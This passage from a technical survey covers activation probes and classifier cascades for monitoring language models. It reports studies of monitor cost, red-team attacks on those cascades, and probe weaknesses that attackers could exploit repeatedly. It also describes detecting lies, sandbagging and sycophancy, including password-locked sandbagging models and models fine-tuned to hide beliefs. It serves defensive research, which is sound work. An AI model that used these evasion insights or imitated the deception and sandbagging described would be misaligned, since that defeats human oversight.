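Because misuse is rare, f, the fraction of traffic escalated, nearly equals the first stage's false-positive rate. Suppose that a probe uses 0.1% of the watched model's compute, a text monitor uses 25%, and the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic. The total is 0.1% + 0.055 · 25%, or about 1.5%, a seventeenth of what the text monitor would use on all traffic. The text monitor accounts for 93% of that total, so halving f would nearly halve the compute used, while eliminating the probe's compute would save very little.

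The text monitor only checks what the probe flags, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the probe's. If the probe catches 90% of misuse and the text monitor would catch 80% on its own, the cascade catches 72% when their errors are independent. It catches 80% if the text monitor misses everything the probe misses, and 70% if they never miss the same case.

If a cascade's two stages make independent errors, its false-positive rate (FPR) is the product of theirs, so it can catch more misuse than its second stage alone at the same FPR. Suppose that harmless scores on a probe and a text monitor are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that misuse scores have the same distribution but average 2.5 higher on the probe and 3 higher on the text monitor. At an FPR of 0.1%, the text monitor alone catches 46% of misuse. If the probe first screens out 94.5% of harmless traffic, the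 text monitor can use a looser threshold with an FPR of 1.8%, because 5.5% of 1.8% is 0.1%. Each stage then catches 82% of misuse, and the cascade catches 67%.

In practice, the two stages make some of the same errors, such as flagging a legitimate question about pathogens. The more their errors on harmless traffic overlap, the smaller the gain from combining them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some of their cascades slightly outperformed the second stage alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. They also warn that this gain may not hold against an attacker, who only has to find inputs that the weaker stage confidently dismisses.

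### What the watched model's layers are worth

The same 2025 study from Anthropic compared monitors that reuse the watched model's computation with separate classifiers that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the watched model. The study trained all of them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had used against other classifiers.

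| Monitor | Cost, % of watched model | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean activation | 0.1 | below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1 | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3 | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | about equal to the 25% classifier |

The compute figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential. The ranking uses the area under the ROC curve at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

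The probe in the third row reads the model's activations after an added question about whether the prompt is harmful. Processing that question took about 30 times as much compute as running the moving-average probe and did not noticeably improve detection.

Retraining the last layer to classify prompts helped much more. The monitor shares all the earlier layers with the watched model, so it needs only one layer of its own. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead gave no clear further improvement.

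Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then used each monitor as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-sized classifier as the second. Both the moving-average probe and the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. When compute was limited to less than 5% of what the full-sized classifier uses, the probe was the better first stage because it left more for the second. By the formula, at a limit of 5%, the retrained layer uses 4.25 points and leaves enough to escalate only 0.75% of traffic, while the probe leaves enough to escalate 4.9%.

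These monitors read only prompts, not replies. The red-teamers attacked different models without knowing about the probes, so the ranking could change if attackers targeted the monitors directly.

### Cascades on live traffic

Anthropic's next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did test cascades under direct attack. It compared four systems for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

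- The older system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies.
- The exchange classifier is a single language model that reads each reply together with its prompt.
- The language-model cascade puts a model about a third as expensive in front of a larger one.
- The probe cascade replaces that cheaper model with a linear probe.

Red-teamers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them that were each at least half as full as an unguarded model's.

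| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Language-model cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade formula accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows. The language-model cascade escalated about 10% of traffic, so it used 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43, times the compute needed to run its second stage on everything. Its first stage made up 77% of that. A probe in its place uses almost no compute, so escalating 5.5% of traffic brings the total to about 0.055. This is about one-eighth of the language-model cascade's compute, which matches the table.

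The probe cascade uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Part of that reduction comes from an updated second-stage classifier, which uses a third as much compute as its predecessor, rather than from the cascade itself.

The probe cascade's traffic figures come from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, in which the system scored live exchanges without blocking them.

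Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe cascade. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. This is good evidence that the large reduction in compute did not make the system much easier to break, but only weak evidence that the system became harder to break, because the counts are so small. If the probe cascade were as vulnerable as the language-model cascade, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time. The monitored models, questions and bounties also differed between some of the tests.

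Red-teaming can also miss attacks that a more determined group would find. Experts outside the bounty program found strategies that worked against the language-model cascade on all the questions, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

#### Combining the two scores

For escalated exchanges, the probe cascade doesn't discard the probe's score. Its final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose two monitors each separate misuse from harmless traffic by m standard deviations, and the correlation between their noise is ρ. Their average then separates the two groups by

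m · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

standard deviations. With m = 3 and an FPR of 0.1%, each monitor alone catches 46% of misuse. The average catches 53% if ρ is 0.8, 65% if ρ is 0.5, and 88% if the noise is independent. A monitor that makes different mistakes can therefore be a better partner than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes.

Probes seem to complement classifiers well. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the scores of a probe and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. A cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier outperformed the Haiku classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the compute. The probe by itself almost matched the Haiku classifier on attacks but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

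#### More than two stages

OpenAI's internal monitoring has more stages. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's activation classifiers inspect every token a model samples and that the system escalates anomalies to automated stages. OpenAI lists a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation above its probes, followed by a human response. The cost formula extends to

C = c₁ + f₁c₂ + f₁f₂c₃ + …,

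where each f is the share of cases that a stage passes on. A late stage can therefore be very expensive. An investigation that costs ten times as much as the original exchange adds only 0.1% to the total if one exchange in 10,000 reaches it.

Monitoring is only one part of what AI safety requires. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, containing increasingly autonomous models may now take substantial computing resources, along with tighter infrastructure controls and slower training.

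*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that OpenAI has also used a different first stage for biological misuse. A fast classifier checks only whether an exchange is about biology, and then one that uses more compute looks for harm. Topic is easier to detect than harm, but the second stage must also process every legitimate biology question.

### Choosing which cases to escalate

The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model classifies the rest. The upper threshold saves the compute needed to check obvious attacks, but it also prevents the language model from correcting the probe's most confident false alarms.

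The monitors' weighted error rate counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a prompt describing what to detect, had an error of 2.04%. The best-supported probe had an error of 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and its mistakes were quite different from Gemini's.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
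| Legitimate security questions flagged | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.51% | 26.25% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks missed | 8.74% | 2.41% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 20.65% | 42.46% |

A cascade in which the probe escalates some prompts to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, this corresponds to sending Flash about 2% of prompts, if those prompts are of typical length. The error was lowest when Flash decided about 8% of cases, and it rose when the probe escalated more. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage did not improve results at any cost level.

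However, the error bars are wide, and they overlap for most of these operating points. The researchers also chose the best escalation rates using the test results, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data. There is fairly strong evidence that a cascade can match Flash's accuracy with a small fraction of the compute, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate.

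In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade to detect high-stakes conversations, which don't necessarily involve misuse. Their attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B ranked conversations about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the compute. But at a 1% false positive rate, the probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model detected 55%.

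McKenzie and colleagues point out that the probe does much better at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which can be acceptable for a first stage. But the probe would then escalate 20% to 40% of traffic, so the cascade would use only 2.5 to 5 times less compute than running the second stage on all traffic. To save much more, a developer needs a probe with high recall at a false-positive rate of a few percent.

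Their cascade escalates the conversations whose scores are closest to the median and averages the two monitors' scores. It beat either monitor alone at a range of budgets, even when the second stage was a 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe. This escalation rule suits their test data, in which half of the conversations are high-stakes and the median falls near the boundary between the groups. In a service where one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the median conversation is clearly harmless, so the rule would escalate the wrong conversations. Fixed thresholds like those in the Gemini cascade avoid this problem.

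### A probe that beats larger models

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI reported that a probe with no second stage outperformed several large language models. Their Iris Cyber Probe is the 350,000-parameter recurrent probe described in the first section. They tested it on 6,282 conversations with coding agents, divided into passages that each contain one request, action or explanation. They compared it with models including Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, received a detailed policy and scored one passage at a time.

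The researchers set each monitor's thresholds so it flagged at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless validation conversations. The table shows the results on the test set.

| Measure | Probe, 5% | Kimi K3, 5% | Probe, 1% | Kimi K3, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
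| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The 20-point gap in the first row comes partly from the choice of thresholds, because the probe also flagged more harmless passages. The probe still does better at equal false-positive rates. Its recall averages about 78% across passage-level false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, compared with about 58% for Kimi K3, based on the published areas under the curve.

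At the looser setting, the two monitors were almost equal at flagging whole conversations. A harmful conversation contained about nine harmful passages on average, and a monitor needs to catch only one of them to flag the conversation. At this setting, the probe was mainly better at finding where the harm occurred, which matters if the developer wants to block one action and let the rest of the session continue. At the stricter setting, the probe also caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful conversations. Reading a conversation once with Kimi K3 takes about 300,000 times as many FLOPs per token as running the probe.

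On isolated requests, the order reversed. Alfano and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones from a public cybersecurity benchmark. The probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962, but all three language models had higher average recall at false-positive rates below 10% (77% to 80%, compared with 75% for the probe). At the stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. GLM-5.3 Flash, which had the next-highest recall, caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. GLM might be the better choice for a monitor that blocks requests outright, because it raised about one-seventh as many false alarms.

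### Why so small a probe can compete

A probe with 350,000 parameters knows far less about computer security than Kimi K3 does, but it has three advantages.

Much of the probe's compute goes into labeling its training data, before the probe is ever used. Reflection's labeling model made several calls per passage to work through a fixed graph of policy questions, exploring both branches when an answer was uncertain. If the branches led to different outcomes, it left the passage unlabeled. Kimi K3 had to decide in a single call. Because the probe was trained on the slower procedure's labels, it can beat a single call without being better than that procedure. The same labels also served as the test's correct answers, which favors a monitor that has learned the labeling model's tendencies, including its mistakes.

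The probe also specializes in one task. It learned from more than a million labeled passages, and its performance was still improving at that size. McKenzie and colleagues found evidence that task-specific training matters. Their own probe initially did worse than a suitably prompted Llama 3.3 70B, but it overtook Llama after further training on examples from the datasets used for testing.

The third advantage is that a probe can use the watched model's computation. Beam uses about 46 billion FLOPs per token to produce the activations that the Iris probe reads. The Iris comparison can't separate the effect of these activations from that of the training data. Anthropic's 2025 experiment separates them better because its probes and separate classifiers were trained on the same prompts. In that experiment, a probe that needed negligible compute still beat a classifier that used 2% as much compute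 as the watched model. The retrained layer also did better on the new test prompts than expected from its validation loss, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute to the larger model underneath it.

### What the probe costs in service

The compute figures above leave out the slowdown described in the first section, where the Iris probe cut Beam's throughput by 4.8% when it shared Beam's chips. If c₁ were 4.8% instead of 0.1%, the cascade from the start of this section would use about 6.2% of the watched model's compute. That is about a quarter of the text monitor's 25%, up from a seventeenth without the slowdown. This comparison leaves out the text monitor's own overheads.

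Running the probe on its own chip nearly eliminated the loss of throughput, but Beam ran on only four chips, so adding a fifth reduced throughput per chip by about 20%. The extra chip also reduced the delay but did not eliminate it. With 64 simultaneous users, the median response took 3.16 seconds without the probe, 3.50 seconds with the probe on its own chip, and 3.72 seconds with the probe on a shared chip.

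### Unfamiliar traffic

A probe's coverage depends heavily on whether its training data resembles the traffic it will monitor. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of the Iris probe only on conversations from their automated red-teaming system. Its average recall at false-positive rates up to 10% was about 88% on new conversations from the same system, but about 43% on conversations from real deployments and outside vendors. A version trained on a similar number of passages from all these sources reached about 69%. Testing the first version only on synthetic conversations would have overestimated its coverage of deployment and vendor conversations by a factor of about two.

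McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 examples from a new dataset significantly improved a probe they had trained only on synthetic conversations. But they used GPT-4o to label the test data and removed the cases it scored as ambiguous. Their manual checks agreed well with the remaining labels, but a deployed monitor also has to handle ambiguous cases.

False alarm rates vary just as much. At the same setting, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a public collection of coding conversations and 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployments. If the probe were the first stage of a cascade, the second stage would use about 12 times as much compute on the deployment traffic as on the public collection, assuming conversations of similar length. Developers therefore have to measure the escalation rate, which determines most of a cascade's compute use, on their own traffic.

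### Persistent attackers

Coverage per attempt is a poor guide to protection when an attacker can try many times. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attacks on Beam (8.27%). Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, and the probe flagged all but 87 by the end of the response, which would lower the success rate to 0.56%.

The attacks covered 88 kinds of harmful behavior, with about 176 attempts at each. Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of them before monitoring and still had at least one unflagged success on 16 after it, a reduction by a factor of about five rather than fifteen. If the remaining successes had been spread evenly at random, about 55 behaviors would have had at least one. Their concentration in only 16 suggests that the probe has specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit repeatedly.

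Shade had also attacked Beam without any feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see which attempts raised an alarm might find more of those weaknesses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* concludes that its methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks like these. Anthropic's red-teaming of the probe cascade is more encouraging, because people attacked the complete system for many hours and found only one high-risk vulnerability. But that system covers a narrow set of dangerous subjects and has a language model behind the probe, so the result does not show how well a probe alone would resist attack.

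## Detecting deception and other behavior that the text does not reveal

A careful reader can usually recognize a request for malware from the conversation, but may not be able to recognize a lie. Suppose an agent reports that it found no errors in a file that contains one. The report is a lie if the agent noticed the error and a mistake if it didn't, but the words are the same in both cases. Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so even the labels that developers use to train and test a monitor for lies are uncertain.

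*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Two related behaviors are sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and sycophancy, where it agrees with a user against its own beliefs.

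*The Oversight Gap* (2026) points out that, for some of these properties, no single transcript can show a violation. A wrong answer on a mathematics test is evidence of sandbagging only if the same model gets the question right under other conditions. In the paper's experiments, text monitors needed both a second run of the model and an explicit rule for comparing the two runs.

A probe might make the second run unnecessary. A model's beliefs depend on its weights, which a text monitor normally does not have. The model uses those weights to compute its activations, so the activations can contain information about its beliefs that the transcript does not.

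### Apollo Research's deception probes

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They used each true statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest character and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They trained the probe to distinguish the two cases using the activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement. Because the statement is the same in both cases, the probe has to rely on what the model carried over from the instruction.

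Some test scenarios were role-plays in which a character had a reason to deceive someone. In another scenario, the model played a stock trader that could trade on an illegal tip and then had to tell its manager whether it had inside information. The probe's score for a reply was the average over the reply's tokens. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the setup with a probe that read layer 22 and a threshold set on 1,000 samples from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary requests.

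Apollo reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% FPR. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and could match this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold so that 1% of harmless tokens, rather than 1% of harmless replies, scored above it. With the correct threshold, recall on the role-plays fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Pooling tokens can hide short replies with high scores. Suppose 2% of harmless replies are 10 tokens long and score high, while the rest are 500 tokens long and score low. The high-scoring replies contribute about 0.04% of all tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed can flag every one of them, which gives an FPR of 2%.

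Even the corrected figure uses a false positive rate measured on ordinary requests. Honest replies in a tense role-play may score higher, and a monitor would have to avoid flagging those too.

Recall can also drop steeply as the threshold gets stricter. A linear probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting runs in which an agent falsified something in its work. It caught 56.8% of these runs when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. The runs came from Gemini, and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's beliefs or intentions and can only have detected signs of falsification in the text.

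### From instructed lies to trained ones

The most worrying lies would come from models that learned to lie in training, without anyone telling them to. To test detectors on such lies, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models into 13 models with hidden behaviors. One believes that the user is female. It uses the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only replies for which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

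They compared four detectors:

- Apollo's probe, retrained for each model.
- A follow-up probe, which asks the model whether it just lied and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- A classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities of the answers.
- GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning.

The table shows the median balanced accuracy of the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest replies that are not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

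| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the cases were selected for having revealing reasoning. Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on these lies, so some signal remained, but the threshold set on ordinary requests was almost useless.

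To find out why the probes failed, Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in the system prompt of an unmodified model. Apollo's probe still performed at chance, so it fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

Earlier tests also found poor transfer. Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, according to a *Literature Review* of the benchmark. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail when moved from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

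### How much of the signal is in the text

Researchers often produce examples of sandbagging by telling a model to underperform, and the model may then mention the plan in its reasoning. A probe can do well on such examples just by recognizing those words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at ICML 2026, tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. It filtered out the tokens that gave the behavior away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, as is standard in tests of text monitors. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

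Filtering may not remove every clue, because attention can copy an instruction into the activations of later tokens. The study therefore also trained models to show the behavior without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

Much of the probes' apparent success therefore came from evidence that a text monitor could also have used. A probe that detects such evidence can still save compute, but it gives little protection against a model whose text looks innocent.

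A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted the characters' false answers as lies because the assistant knows they are false. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed which answers were false.

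In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Values below 0.5 mean the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than correct ones.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
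|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes seem to have partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts, including cases in which the system prompt required the wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer always meant answering truthfully. The new probe is also linear, so the information had been linearly readable all along, and the earlier probes had missed it because of their training data.

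This is encouraging, but the falsehoods all contradict well-known facts, so a text monitor with access to those facts could also catch them. The new probe also has no reported recall at a low false-positive rate, and its training data was designed to remove the confusions that the tests measured.

Text-based detectors can also learn the wrong thing. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al.) tested a sandbagging detector that reads numerical summaries of a model's text. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and sandbagging answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognize the models' writing.

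### A sandbagging audit

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection against people trying to defeat it. A red team fine-tuned five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing the password.

One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated the output probabilities of a much weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. After up to 160 person-hours, the blue team suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment.

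The team had also run probes like Apollo's, which had given Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but it did not trust them enough to rely on them. Later analysis showed that the probes scored Cedar higher for deception when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, even after accounting for whether its answers were correct. This is good evidence that activations can reveal sandbagging that readers of the text miss. But it comes from a single model, and on tic-tac-toe the probes rated Cedar's good moves as more deceptive than its deliberate blunders.

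The probes failed on the other sandbagging model, Oak. Its probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The red team had also trained Oak and an honest model, Baobab, to overuse double negatives and repeat answer options. The blue team could see that both habits raised the probe scores but had no way to correct for this.

In a second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on one correct solution raised its performance so much that the team identified it as a sandbagger. The same method would have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time. It also raised Baobab's accuracy on a science test by 10 percentage points, so the team still suspected Baobab. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning a model and repeating a test takes far more compute than running a probe, though an auditor needs to do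 it only once per model and test.

### Why the labels are uncertain

To measure a detector's recall, researchers need cases they know are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not have enough of these cases.

Some deceptive behavior is a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, unlike a poker player who bluffs. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever its input contains a trigger may be more like the insect, in which case a detector of strategic deception would be correct not to flag it.

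Other examples may be fiction. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's rigid posture and rush of adrenaline, as a story would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen might therefore be a mistake rather than a lie.

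These problems affect a large share of labels. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally and then again under pressure, and treated contradictory answers as possible lies. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of them changed.

Cooney and colleagues checked a Liars' Bench dataset in which models give wrong answers to dangerous questions. Their automated checker disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the cases labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. If the checker was right and those 34% were not lies, even a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the cases labeled as lies.

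Labeling lies from the model's written reasoning is more reliable, but it finds only the lies the model writes about. A probe trained or tested on these cases might detect the writing instead of the lie. Fine-tuning a belief into a model does not solve the problem either, because researchers still have to verify that the model holds the belief.

Detectors that use far more compute than a probe can also perform poorly on new kinds of lies. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify their own statements as lies or truths. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. But some of the test conversations contained explicit instructions to lie, which make the lies easy to detect for any monitor that is given the whole conversation.

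### Training a probe on a few real cases

Developers who catch a model deceiving them might have only a handful of examples to train a probe on. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that probes can learn from so few if there are many negative examples. The paper tested probes on detecting spam emails, with 1,750 harmless examples, and on detecting dishonest answers from MASK, with 340 honest ones.

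When probes were trained on only 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negative examples worked better than using an equal number. For the five best types of probe, using them all raised average recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. Doubling the number of positive examples by adding ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the synthetic examples. Larger models generally needed fewer examples.

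These results apply to test cases that resemble the training data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to text messages, the extra negative examples lowered recall by 3.1 points. Spam is also visible in the text, and the MASK labels are open to the objection about fiction. The study is good evidence that a few examples can be enough to train a probe for a property the model represents clearly, but it did not test lies that the text does not reveal.

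*I've Decided to Leak* (2025) provides better evidence that activations can reveal a decision before the text does. Before a model had written any tokens, linear probes predicted whether it would reveal its confidential system prompt, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 even on new system prompts and new attacks. However, the attack is in the text the model reads, so some of the signal may come from how persuasive the attack is.

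### Activation readers that write text

A probe answers one question that a developer chose in advance. Other tools turn an activation vector into text, which might reveal problems nobody had thought to train a probe for:

- The logit lens applies the model's final step to activations from an earlier layer and lists the most likely tokens.
- An activation oracle is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt.
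- A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model. One writes a short description of an activation vector h, and the other turns the description back into a vector r. Training minimizes 1 − cos(r, h), where the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

The last two take much more compute than a probe. Writing a 100-token description with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 trillion FLOPs, roughly 200 million times as many as running a linear probe on the same vector.

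*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens, so it can often answer by paraphrasing the surrounding text. On three tasks where paraphrasing could not help, the oracles performed at or near chance. One of these tasks was to recognize when the model had changed its answer to please the user but justified it without mentioning the user. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting that researchers had altered the activations.

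*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder's descriptions mean what they appear to mean. Suppose the first copy swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the second copy swapped them back. Reconstruction would be just as good, but a person reading the descriptions would draw the wrong conclusion.

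Denamganaï then measured how much the descriptions help a monitor. The monitor had to rank a true account of a conversation above eight false ones that each changed one or two details. The score is

(A − F) / (1 − F),

where A is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one, and F is the same share when the monitor reads a description from an unrelated conversation. With A = 0.615 and F = 0.56, for example, the score is about 12%.

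A language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the transcript. When it read the autoencoder's descriptions instead, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens.

In those tests, the transcript contained the answer. Denamganaï also tested whether monitors could detect a fact about the model's own processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. To label each answer, Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading any of the three kinds of text recovered little of the information.

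The comparison favors the probe, which learned from labeled examples of this exact question. The oracle was only asked to "Describe this text" and read a layer it had not trained on. A more specific question might have worked better, but a developer who knows what to ask and has labeled examples can train a probe using much less compute.

### Four explanations of a miss

When a probe fails to flag a response labeled as a lie, there are at least four possible explanations. The model may not represent deception at all, or it may represent it in a form that the probe cannot read. It may represent deception differently from how it did in the probe's training data. The label may also be wrong because the model was not lying.

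| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Not represented | Train linear and non-linear probes on many verified cases from the new setting | All of them stay near chance |
| Unreadable form | Train both kinds of probe on the same cases | Only the non-linear probe works |
| Different in the new setting | Train a new linear probe there | The new probe works and the old one does not |
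| Wrong label | Check the missed cases with a second run or another source of evidence | Many of them were not lies |

The labels have to come first, because the other three experiments depend on them. A useful check is whether the supposed belief affects other tasks, as the belief about the user's gender affected the French translation.

If every probe fails, the property may still be present in a form that none of them could learn from the data. If only a non-linear probe works, the probe may have computed the property itself rather than reading it from the model's activations. Training the same probe on the activations of a model that reads the text but does not have the belief would help rule this out.

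The third explanation needs an additional test, because an old probe also fails in a new setting if it learned the wrong thing, as the probes that tracked obedience did. Developers can train one linear probe on both settings together. If it works on new examples from both, the model has a common direction for the property and the old probe missed it, as von Klinski and colleagues found. If it fails but separate probes work, the representation has changed. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance. Pressure from a monitor might also change them, since *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports that training a model with a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evasion.

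Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the misses on the trained lies that Cooney and colleagues studied, because the hidden beliefs appeared in the models' reasoning and affected other tasks. The researchers also considered small neural networks when choosing their classifiers, which makes it somewhat less likely that the information was in a form the probes could not read. But they trained the probes on instructed lies, so the results do not show whether a probe trained on the fine-tuned models' own lies would work.

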